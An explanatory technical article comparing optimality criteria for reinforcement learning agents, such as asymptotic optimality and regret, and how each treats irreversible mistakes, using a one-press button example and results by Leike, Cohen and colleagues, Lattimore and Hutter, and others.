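# Choosing the optimality criterion for safety guarantees in learning agents

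## Learning agents, irreversible mistakes and a test case

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, in an environment whose workings they do not initially know. An optimality criterion is a formal condition for judging whether such a program has learned well, or safely. The five main families of criteria are asymptotic optimality, regret, PAC sample complexity, Bayes-optimality, and constraints on expected cost or on the probability of failure. They differ most when the program can make a mistake that it can never undo. A proof that an agent is "optimal" therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion it uses.

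### The loop

At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an environment as a function that takes a history and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. A policy takes a history and gives a probability distribution over the next action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the field from learning on labelled examples by the fact that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. The agent sees only what followed from the action it took, so it has to explore, meaning try other actions, to find out about them.

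A learning algorithm is a single fixed policy, even if it makes mistakes early on and acts competently later. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a policy takes the whole history as its input, so the same function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, depending on what those histories contain.

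Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm on the reward it earns while it learns, because some mistakes made during learning can't be undone. A program that sorts photographs can make a million errors in training and lose only computing time. But a robot that learns on a factory floor may break its arm on the first morning, and that damage counts as part of its performance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that there is no point in learning a good policy if the agent does irreparable damage in the process.

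### Value and the effective horizon

Comparing policies takes a rule that turns a stream of rewards into a single number. The usual rule gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, where the weights add up to a finite total. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given the history $h_{<t}$ before step $t$, is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

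Value is the expected weighted sum of future rewards, divided by the sum of the remaining weights. The division keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without it, the value of every policy would fall to zero as the remaining weights shrank, and Cohen and colleagues note that every claim about the long run would then be trivial. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy can attain from the same history.

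The most common weights are geometric, with $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. Kaelbling and colleagues say $\gamma$ can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical device that keeps the sum finite. The interpretation matters somewhat for safety. If $\gamma$ is a survival probability, it implies a death rate that the agent's actions cannot change, so any death the agent causes has to be modelled as part of the environment.

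Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of steps $k$ with $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight lies beyond it. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is always 459 steps. With weights of $1/k^2$ and the same tolerance, the horizon at step $t$ is roughly $99t$, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. A disaster beyond the horizon hardly changes the value. For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ can raise its value by 0.02 through some quick gain, but doing so loses all reward from 500 steps ahead. To maximize its value, it should take the gain, because the loss lowers the value by less than 0.007.

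These choices matter even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small, fully known environment in which the agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, and then collects the resulting rewards. If only the next five steps count, A is best, with a total reward of 6 against 0 for the others. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, B is best at 59.0, followed by C at 58.5 and A at 16.2. C has the highest long-run average reward.

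### Traps, and how theorems avoid them

A trap is a situation that an agent enters by taking some action and from which no policy can reach a good future. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the simplest possible example. In the starting state, action *a* always gives a reward of 1. Action *b* leads to a second state, where every action gives a reward of 0 forever.

Kosoy distinguishes a trap from a long delay by letting $\gamma$ approach 1, so that the distant future matters more, and comparing the best value still attainable after each action. An action enters a trap if the limit of this value is lower than for the best action available. A detour of a hundred steps loses at most $100(1-\gamma)$ of value, which vanishes in the limit, but the loss from *b* stays at 1 however patient the agent is. A catastrophe is a single event that causes a loss nothing later can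 make good. Plaut and colleagues have in mind events like car crashes, which no amount of excellent driving afterwards can repair.

Most guarantees in the field assume that there are no traps, some of them through assumptions about the structure of the environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the latest observation, called the state, holds everything relevant to what comes next. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. "Ergodic" is the stronger term, but its usage is inconsistent. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reserves it for MDPs in which every policy that looks only at the current state keeps returning to all the states, so the agent cannot get stuck whatever it does. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires only that some policy connect any two states,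 which is much closer to "communicating". Either property removes the danger because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, the agent can recover from every mistake.

Ergodicity has another sense, which applies to rewards rather than states. A stream of rewards is ergodic when the average over many parallel runs matches the average along one long run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) cites Russian roulette as the classic example of a reward stream that is not ergodic, since the expected winnings per round may look attractive but anyone who keeps playing eventually dies.

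The other common device is the reset. Episodic learning divides the run into episodes and returns the agent to the start after each one. Leike remarks that an agent that loses at an Atari game plays again, so it has no strong reason to be careful, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing because it no longer works. A scoring rule can serve the same purpose without an actual restart. Kosoy describes one that compares each episode only with the best play from wherever the earlier episodes left the agent. A trap entered in episode 3 then counts against episode 3 but not against later episodes, because the play they are compared with also starts in the trap.

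A rescuer would also do. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent an extra action that calls a human to bring it back from an irreversible state. With reliable rescue a trap shrinks to an expense, but that presupposes a state from which someone can still bring the agent back. (Help before the mistake, from a mentor who acts in the agent's place, is a different arrangement.)

These assumptions are reasonable in some settings. Games and simulators can be restarted, and Cohen and colleagues grant that their negative results in one sense justify the ergodicity assumption, since they show how poor the prospects are without it. But the assumptions fit the physical world badly. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), exploration methods that simply favour rarely visited states depend on ergodicity, and most physical systems would break before such a method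 had explored much.

Letting the agent do its dangerous learning in a laboratory helps only to the extent that the laboratory resembles the world, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training did not contain. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that the world has no traps with the assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. When the noise has some other shape, the algorithm often does only slightly worse, but an algorithm designed for a world without traps can fail completely in a world with them, because its design disregards the possibility of total failure.

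### What a criterion fixes

When traps are possible, four details of a criterion need checking. The first is which steps count. A criterion can count every step, ignore any finite stretch at the beginning, or evaluate only the policy at the end of training. If the early steps do not count, the criterion omits the act that caused the ruin and counts only its consequences.

Whether those consequences count against the agent depends on what the criterion compares it with. In Kosoy's example, an agent that has taken *b* gets a reward of 0 at every step from then on. It loses 1 per step compared with a policy that took *a* from the beginning, but it loses nothing compared with the best policy from its current state, because no policy can get more than 0 from there. Other criteria compare the agent's performance with a mentor's or set a fixed limit on harm.

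Guarantees also differ in how they combine losses. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, show that several well-known guarantees are different summaries of the same sequence of shortfalls, one per episode. One summary adds the shortfalls together, and another counts how many exceed some threshold $\varepsilon$. Suppose one agent falls short by 0.01 in each of a hundred episodes, and another falls short by 1 in a single episode and is perfect in the rest. Both totals are 1, but with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the counts are 0 and 1. Dann and colleagues worry about this in medicine, where frequent mild side effects and a rare severe complication can have the same total.

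Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply payoffs instead. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of surviving the whole run. If the shortfalls above were chances of catastrophe, the agent with a hundred small ones would survive with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37 per cent, and the other agent would have no chance of surviving.

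The remaining choice is how the guarantee treats randomness between runs and uncertainty about the environment. Runs within one environment can turn out differently, so a criterion can either average over them or require something of all but a fraction $\delta$ of them, with no requirement on the rest. For example, an agent that loses everything (a loss of 1) in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the others has an average loss of 0.01, and it also satisfies the statement "no loss at all, with probability 99 per cent". The agent also does not know which environment it is in. A guarantee may hold in every environment of some class, including the worst, or only on average, weighted by a prior (a probability for each environment, fixed in advance).

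### The button

Theorists usually illustrate traps with a pair of environments called heaven and hell. In Leike's version, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the second environment swaps the two actions. The pair shows that no agent can be sure of doing well in both environments. It is less useful as a test of caution, because the agent has no cautious option and must take one of two actions it knows nothing about.

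The test case therefore gives the agent a decent safe option, ordinary work, which yields a reward of 1/2 per step. The agent also has a button that it may press once. In the good environment, the press and every later step each yield a reward of 1. In the bad environment, they each yield 0, whatever the agent does. Before the press, both environments give the same observations and the same reward for work, so the agent cannot tell them apart by waiting or watching.

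Pressing is irreversible in both environments, but it is a trap only in the bad one. Working rules out no later action, so an agent that has worked for a thousand steps can still press on the next one. If the environment is the good one, the agent has lost 1/2 in reward for each step it waited.

Before the press there is only one possible history of any given length, a string of work and half-rewards. A policy therefore comes down to a list of probabilities: $q_0$ that the agent presses at once, $q_1$ that it works for one step and then presses, and in general $q_n$ that it presses after $n$ steps of work. Whatever is left over when these are added together is the probability that it never presses. The list has to be the same in both environments, because the agent has nothing to tell them apart by. With geometric discounting, the values from the first step are

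$$V_{\text{good}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} q_n\gamma^n, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} q_n\gamma^n.$$

| Policy | Value in the good environment | Value in the bad environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press at once | 1 | 0 |
| Work for $n$ steps, then press | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\gamma^n$ | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\gamma^n$ |

A policy loses as much in the bad environment as it gains in the good one. This symmetry is deliberate, so that the payoffs favour neither pressing nor refraining and any verdict has to come from the criterion. The example is also artificial in other ways. Real hazards often come with near misses, warnings and similar cases to learn from, but the button has none of these, which makes the test harsh but clean. The question for each criterion is whether an agent that satisfies it must, may or must not press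 the button, and, if it does press, when and with what probability.

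## Asymptotic optimality and why it leaves the learning period unconstrained

An agent that starts out ignorant of its environment can't act optimally from the first step, because it needs time to learn which environment it is in. Asymptotic optimality therefore concerns only the agent's performance in the limit. It requires the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value to shrink to zero over time in every environment in some class.

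The class of environments is usually very large. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, wanted a definition for an agent that could learn chess, driving or lawn-mowing from scratch, so they included every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Cohen and colleagues add environments that involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Both classes contain the two button environments, as well as environments that run normally for a million years and then change their rules.

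### The strong, weak and in-mean forms

Write $\Delta_t$ for the gap at step $t$ in environment $\nu$:

$$\Delta_t = V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Here $V_\nu^*$ is the optimal value, and $h_{<t}$ is the history that the agent's own behaviour has produced. The gap lies between 0 and 1. It is how much more the best policy would earn from now on than the agent will, so it excludes rewards already lost. The definitions differ only in how the gap must converge.

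| Form | Condition, in every environment of the class | What the agent may go on doing forever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, $\Delta_t$ goes to 0 | Explore, if the expected loss from exploring shrinks to zero |
| Weak | With probability 1, the average of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_t$ goes to 0 | Make serious mistakes in a vanishing share of its steps |
| In mean | The expected value of $\Delta_t$ goes to 0 | Make serious mistakes with a probability that vanishes over time |

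Leike also lists convergence in probability, which is equivalent to the in-mean form because the gap is bounded. Strong optimality implies the other two forms, neither of which implies the other.

An example from Leike separates the weak form from the strong and in-mean forms. One slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it does not converge to zero and the agent fails the strong form. It also fails the in-mean form, because nothing is random and the expected gap equals the actual gap. It passes the weak form because the mistakes become so rare that the average gap converges to zero.

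Whether any agent can meet these definitions depends partly on whether it may randomize. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. In their first environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each one lowers its value. A second environment looks the same to this agent, but a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never makes a run that long, so it never discovers the reward and stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

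An agent can avoid the proof's conclusion by exploring at random, with a probability that shrinks to zero slowly enough that it still explores infinitely often. The expected loss then also shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues point to Inq, which explores this way and is strongly optimal under geometric discounting. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. Leike proves that it meets the in-mean form. It fails the strong form because it keeps following each drawn policy even when abandoning the exploration would yield more reward. Leike leaves open whether it meets the weak form, while Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal.

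Lattimore and Hutter also construct a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. At each step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of coin-flip actions lasting about $\log k$ steps. Outside the bursts, it plays the best policy for the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything seen so far. Over the first million steps, it averages about 14 bursts and, with natural logarithms, roughly a hundred steps of exploration, so an observer would see competent behaviour almost all the time.

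Weak asymptotic optimality is harder to achieve for more far-sighted agents. With discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, exploring for one full horizon takes about as long as the agent has already been running. That keeps even the average shortfall from going to zero, and no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why any finite stretch can go badly

Asymptotic optimality puts no condition on the learning period almost entirely because the limit of a sequence doesn't depend on its first $N$ terms. But the argument needs one more step, because an agent that begins differently also ends up in a different situation.

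Let $\pi$ be a policy that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, with geometric discounting. For any number $N$ and any behaviour over the first $N$ steps, however reckless, we can build a new policy that behaves this way for $N$ steps and then runs $\pi$ as if step $N+1$ were its first.

Whatever happened in the opening, the rest of the environment is computable, because a program can store the opening as a fixed preface. So $\pi$'s gap goes to zero there, as it does in every computable environment. Starting late doesn't change the value, because geometric weights keep the same proportions from any starting point. The new policy follows $\pi$ after step $N$, so its gap also goes to zero as $t$ grows. The first $N$ gaps don't affect this limit. They don't affect the long-run average either, because they add at most $N$ to the sum and so at most $N/t$ to the average over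 $t$ steps, and $N/t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

The new policy is therefore also asymptotically optimal. The argument does not limit $N$, which could be a thousand steps or a trillion, or what the agent does during those steps.

The criterion therefore also sets no limit on how long learning can take. Under the strong form, each run in each environment eventually reaches a step after which the gap stays below a given $\varepsilon$, but the definition doesn't bound that step. Leike compares the convergence-in-probability form with a PAC result. In both, the probability that the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ short of optimal eventually falls below $\delta$. A PAC result also bounds how long this takes, usually by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and Leike notes that no such bound is possible in general environments.

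No finite record of an agent's behaviour, good or bad, can show whether the agent is asymptotically optimal, because any such record could be the start of an asymptotically optimal policy. Leike describes such criteria as "tail events", for which any finite number of steps is irrelevant, and remarks that the agent can be arbitrarily lazy.

He also sees a conflict with discounting, which gives the present more weight than the future. Asymptotic optimality depends only on what happens in the limit, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it puts no condition on any of the first 459 steps, which carry 99 per cent of the weight in the agent's initial value. An agent can earn nothing over those steps, have an initial value below 0.01, and still satisfy the definition.

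Leike defends asymptotic optimality mostly on the grounds that the alternatives are worse in general environments. Bayes-optimality depends heavily on the prior, and no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time when traps are possible. Asymptotic optimality is attainable and its definition needs no prior, and Leike finds no other non-trivial criterion with both properties. He still doesn't consider the matter settled, and ends his discussion by asking what a good criterion would be. Lattimore and Hutter also acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

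### How ruin closes the gap

A long but finite period of bad behaviour would matter less if the agent always had to make up for it. But the gap, like some other measures, does not penalise an agent for being in a trap it has already entered.

Suppose an agent in the bad button environment works for a long time and then presses. With $k$ steps to go before the press, the best attainable value is 1/2, the agent's value is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\gamma^k$, and the gap is $\tfrac12\gamma^k$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap is about 0.003 when the press is 500 steps away, about 0.18 when it is 100 steps away, and 1/2 at the moment of the press. One step later the gap is 0 and stays there, so the agent is now optimal by this measure, because both it and the best policy earn nothing from then on.

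If an agent never presses in the good environment, its value is 1/2 while the best attainable value is 1, so the gap stays at 1/2 forever. The payoffs in the two environments mirror each other exactly, but the criterion counts a missed gain against the agent for as long as the gain remains available and stops counting a ruin once it is complete.

Lattimore and Hutter note in the paper that defines the criterion that even an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" state would count as optimal. They write that this seems unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment where it can get stuck. Leike concludes that the criterion gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps.

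### The demand to try everything

The argument so far shows only that an asymptotically optimal agent may ruin itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about the environment, such an agent must keep trying everything it can do, including things that can destroy it.

The assumption is that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Formally, the upper limit of the agent's value stays below 1 with probability 1. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't give close to the maximum for nearly all of the agent's horizon. The assumption matters because an agent that receives the best possible reward forever has nothing better to find. If designers gave an agent near-maximal rewards forever and it could recognize this, it could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues note that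 this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

Their "Try Everything" lemma shows that if a situation recurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will carry out every finite computable plan from that situation infinitely often. A situation here is any set of histories that a program can recognize, such as "the last observation was a red light".

The proof uses a hypothetical environment. Suppose the plan is a single action, touching a live wire, and the agent touches the wire exactly four times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. The hypothetical environment behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth touch, after which every reward is 1 forever.

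1. The agent never makes the fifth touch, so the imagined environment gives it the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the true one. It behaves identically in both.
2. In the imagined environment, the optimal value is 1 whenever the wire is within reach, because one more touch brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because its rewards are those of the true environment, which has no heaven.
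4. The gap in the imagined environment therefore stays above some positive number infinitely often. But that environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and a strongly optimal agent must close the gap there as well. This is a contradiction.

The same argument works for any number in place of four, so the agent can't stop after any finite number of touches. For longer plans, Cohen and colleagues argue by induction. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often, it is one step away from the heaven of some imagined environment each time. The same contradiction then shows that it must also take the last step infinitely often.

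An asymptotically optimal agent has to test the imagined environment, however unlikely it is. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very improbable and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be passing up something enormous every day. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The lemma leads to the theorem about destruction (Theorem 1). For a strongly optimal agent in an environment without heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a recurring, recognizable situation from which some computable plan of fixed length would bring it about with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent executes that plan infinitely often. Each execution leaves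 at most a $1-\varepsilon$ chance that the event fails to happen. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance that the event has still not happened is below 0.7 per cent after 500 executions, and with infinitely many it is zero.

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the destruction of the agent. They leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event, but it could mean that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. In their view, a real-world agent that has lost every means of destroying itself has lost much of its capacity. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen is a hazard. They accept that "incapacitated" would be an odd word for a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway.

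Theorem 2 is a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents. Under the same assumption, every event either happens or stops being accessible from situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps, rather than from all situations that recur infinitely often.

"Incapacitated" also covers some benign cases. If somebody takes the dangerous equipment away after a thousand steps, or if the risk of each attempt fades towards zero, destruction counts as inaccessible, and the agent may survive and otherwise be fine. The theorem proves that an asymptotically optimal agent can't survive indefinitely by its own restraint while a real chance of destruction keeps recurring, but it doesn't prove that every such agent dies.

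Cohen and colleagues also simulated Inq, Thompson sampling and another agent, BayesExp, on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells dispensed rewards, and every cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Over 20 runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps, while an agent that left exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor did better. The agents planned only approximately, and only six steps ahead, so the simulation illustrates the theorems rather than testing them. It does show that agents can fall into traps early, whereas the theorems would allow them to take a billion steps first.

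A larger penalty may do little to deter this kind of exploration. When BayesExp and Inq explore, they choose the actions with the highest expected information gain, regardless of reward. Thompson sampling does take rewards into account, but only those in the environment it has sampled, where the cell in front of the agent may be harmless.

### The button under asymptotic optimality

In the button example, a policy is asymptotically optimal in both environments if and only if it presses the button with probability 1. This holds for all three forms of asymptotic optimality.

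Let $q_\infty$ be the probability that the agent never presses, and let $Q_n$ be the probability that it has not pressed during the first $n$ steps. In the good environment, the best attainable value before the press is 1. After $n$ steps of work, the agent's own value is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{q_{n+k}}{Q_n}\gamma^k \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac12\left(1-\frac{q_\infty}{Q_n}\right).$$

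The inequality holds because discounting can only lower the sum, and without discounting the sum is the probability that the agent will press at some point from now on. So the gap is at least $q_\infty/(2Q_n)$. As $n$ grows, $Q_n$ falls towards $q_\infty$. If $q_\infty$ is above zero, the gap approaches 1/2 on every run in which the agent never presses. Those runs have positive probability, which violates the strong and weak forms. The expected gap also stays at $q_\infty/2$ or more, which violates the in-mean form.

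Conversely, suppose the agent eventually presses with probability 1. After the press, the gap is 0 in both environments, since the agent gets the only reward available, whether 1 or 0. The gap therefore reaches zero on almost every run, and the expected gap at any step is at most the probability that the agent hasn't pressed yet, which goes to zero.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button, and in the bad environment it is ruined with probability 1. The criterion leaves the timing open. The agent may press at step 1 or at step one billion. It may also press with probability $1/(t+1)$ at each step $t$ until it has pressed. The chance that it hasn't pressed after $n$ steps is then $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero so slowly that the average waiting time is infinite.

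A little more caution breaks the guarantee. If the agent presses with probability $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, the chance that it never presses is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac12.$$

This agent is not asymptotically optimal because it survives the bad environment only half the time. Any positive chance of permanent restraint disqualifies an agent.

The example also shows what the Try Everything lemma adds. The bad environment has no heaven, and the good environment is the one imagined in the proof, which is identical to the bad one up to the first press and gives the maximum reward from then on. The agent cannot avoid pressing the button through incapacitation, because working never removes the button.

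Thompson sampling gives a feel for the speed. Suppose it begins with equal belief in the two environments. Work teaches it nothing, so its beliefs stay at one half each until it presses. Every time it draws an environment, it has an even chance of drawing the good one, and then it presses at once. The chance that it is still working after ten draws is less than one in a thousand. If it begins with a belief of only one in a thousand in the good environment, the process takes longer, with an even chance of survival after 693 draws, but it ends the same way. (Elsewhere Thompson sampling has attractive properties, including sublinear regret under suitable discounting when the agent can recover from its mistakes.)

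The timing also shows that the criterion fits poorly with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that presses at step one billion has an initial value of almost exactly 1/2 in both environments, as does a policy that never presses. The difference is negligible to an agent that discounts this way, but only the policy that eventually presses is asymptotically optimal.

### Is the class of environments too wide?

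A natural objection is that these results come from too strong a requirement. An agent that must do well in every computable environment must do well even in worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, or where the five-hundredth electric shock leads to paradise. People know that they don't live in such a world, so they can leave an electric wire alone and still act very well. On this view, a machine should be able to do the same.

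Cohen and colleagues chose the wide class because they wanted results about advanced agents in the real world, which an agent can't fully observe or reduce to a short list of states. They say that if they had proved the result only for simple Markov decision processes, readers could hope that the difficulty would go away in practice as AI improved, as they might hope that self-driving cars will stop crashing. Their result applies to every agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

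That only partly answers the charge of unrealistic generality, since a designer might well rule some environments out. But people are very confident, but not certain, that the laws of physics will hold tomorrow, and most of the uncertainty that matters is much less exotic. A laboratory considering a new line of research may have a serious chance of a great benefit and a serious chance of a disaster, and it can find out which only by going ahead. It can accept the risk, or it can forgo the knowledge and any good policies that might have come from it. A society that slows down an area of science because of what it might uncover has chosen to forgo the knowledge.

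The problem does not require a very general class of environments. The button example uses only two, and neither involves strange physics. For any given dangerous act, the argument uses only environments in which trying that act once more turns out very well. Narrowing the class protects the agent only if it removes all of those environments or lets the agent recognize them safely. A designer who can do that for every dangerous act already knows which acts are never worth taking, and has put the essential safety knowledge in by hand.

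The objection is stronger when it is about exploration that people consider safe. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether he will like it, but he is confident that it won't poison him. An agent could explore in the same way, trying things whose outcome is uncertain only within harmless limits. This seems sensible, but it generally isn't asymptotically optimal over a wide class of environments, because the agent never tests the options that look dangerous, and one of them might give the best reward. Leike makes the same point about traps, which an asymptotically optimal agent must explore in case they contain "hidden treasure". He credits Toby Ord with the observation that in environments without recovery, an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

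The deeper difficulty is that the guarantee must hold in every environment, so an environment that is almost certainly not the real one counts as much as the most plausible one. An agent that weighs environments by their probability, as a Bayes-optimal agent does, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it then gives up the guarantee in the environments it has neglected.

### Safety in the limit and safety for a lifetime

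The same issue arises for safety properties unrelated to exploration. Researchers have proved that agents of some designs become harmless in the limit with probability 1. A guarantee that an agent is safe for its entire life would be much better, if it can be proved.

There is a simple argument that nobody can guarantee an agent's lifelong safety with probability 1. Suppose value learning is solved, and an agent correctly infers what people want from what it observes. Such an agent must be able to reach almost any conclusion about human wishes, depending on the evidence, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. The probability of lifelong safety is therefore below 1.

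The argument plausibly doesn't rule out safety in the limit. Over a long time, the fraction of bits that cosmic rays corrupt settles to its tiny average rate, and a competent learner should cope with that much noise. This would explain why a limit result can be achievable when a lifetime result with probability 1 is not. Lacking the lifetime result doesn't make the value learner dangerous, since any sensible person would accept the risk of cosmic rays happening to corrupt just the wrong bits.

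"Not safe with probability 1" means that the chance of failure is above zero, not that failure is certain or even likely. If the chance of fatal corruption were a constant $10^{-15}$ at every step, the total risk over a billion steps would be about one in a million, and it would reach 1 only over an infinite run. If the chance at step $t$ were $10^{-15}/t^2$, the total risk would stay below $2\times10^{-15}$ even over an infinite run. The chance plausibly declines in some way, because an agent with more experience should need more false evidence before its beliefs change. And no real agent will run for infinitely many steps.

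The argument also doesn't rule out stronger guarantees than limits. A finite-time bound guarantees that after a certain number of steps the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is much more informative for a designer than a limit. Such bounds exist for finite Markov decision processes but probably can't be obtained for general environments. Lattimore and Hutter observe that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes also count a trapped agent as optimal, so finite-time bounds don't automatically deal with traps either.

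Cosmic rays rule out a failure probability of exactly zero. A designer may still be able to keep the probability below one in a million over the whole run, including the learning period. But in the bad button environment, every asymptotically optimal agent fails at some point with probability 1.

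## Regret: adding up losses from the first step

Asymptotic optimality ignores everything the agent has already lost. Regret counts it. It is the total reward an agent gives up, from the first step on, compared with a policy that knew the environment all along. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, the regret over $T$ steps is

$$R_T(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right].$$

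The first term is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve in $T$ steps, and the second is the agent's expected total reward over those steps. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward lost at step 1 counts as much as one lost at step $T$.

Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret rather than zero regret, because an ignorant agent has to lose something while it learns. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step, $R_T/T$, goes to zero. Leike counts a class of environments as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every environment in the class. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear, while a constant shortfall of 0.001 per step gives linear regret. Both come to 1,000 after a million steps, but after a trillion steps the sublinear regret is a million and the linear regret is a billion.

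### Expected, high-probability and Bayesian regret

The formula above gives the expected regret, which averages over all the chance events in a run. The high-probability form uses what the agent actually earns in each run, and requires the shortfall to stay below some bound in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. In a stricter, "uniform" version, the bound must hold at every $T$ at once in those runs.

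Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy even the uniform version and still have linear expected regret. This can happen if the agent ruins itself early in the runs that the guarantee exempts, because those runs can then add about $\delta T$ to the expected regret.

Bayesian regret averages the expected regret over environments, weighting each by its prior probability. An environment with a prior probability of one in a million can add at most $T/1{,}000{,}000$ to the total, however badly the agent does there. The benchmark in each environment doesn't depend on the agent, so minimizing Bayesian regret is the same as maximizing the prior-weighted expected reward.

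### Where the comparison starts

Regret is sensitive to traps because the benchmark policy starts in the agent's initial state. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that takes the ruinous action *b* at step 1 therefore has a regret of $T$.

Not every definition of regret makes this comparison. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) compares the agent with the optimal policy along the optimal policy's own path. It contrasts this with an earlier definition by Strehl and Littman, which compares the two along the learner's path. Under that earlier definition, once the agent enters a trap, the optimal policy is also evaluated from inside the trap.

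In the bad button environment, an agent that presses the button immediately has a regret of $T/2$ by the first method, since it could have kept working. By the second method, which adds up gaps in value, it loses 1/2 when it presses and nothing afterwards. Over a million steps, its regret is 500,000 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. Plaut and colleagues group the second kind of regret with asymptotic optimality, as a less obvious way of assuming that every error is recoverable.

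### Heaven and hell

When regret includes the full loss from traps, no agent can keep it low in every environment. Leike shows this with a pair of heaven-and-hell environments taken from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In the first environment, action $\alpha$ leads to hell and action $\beta$ leads to heaven. In the second, $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ leads to hell. An agent that takes $\alpha$ has a regret of $T$ in the first environment and 0 in the second, and an agent that takes $\beta$ has a regret of 0 in the first and $T$ in the second.

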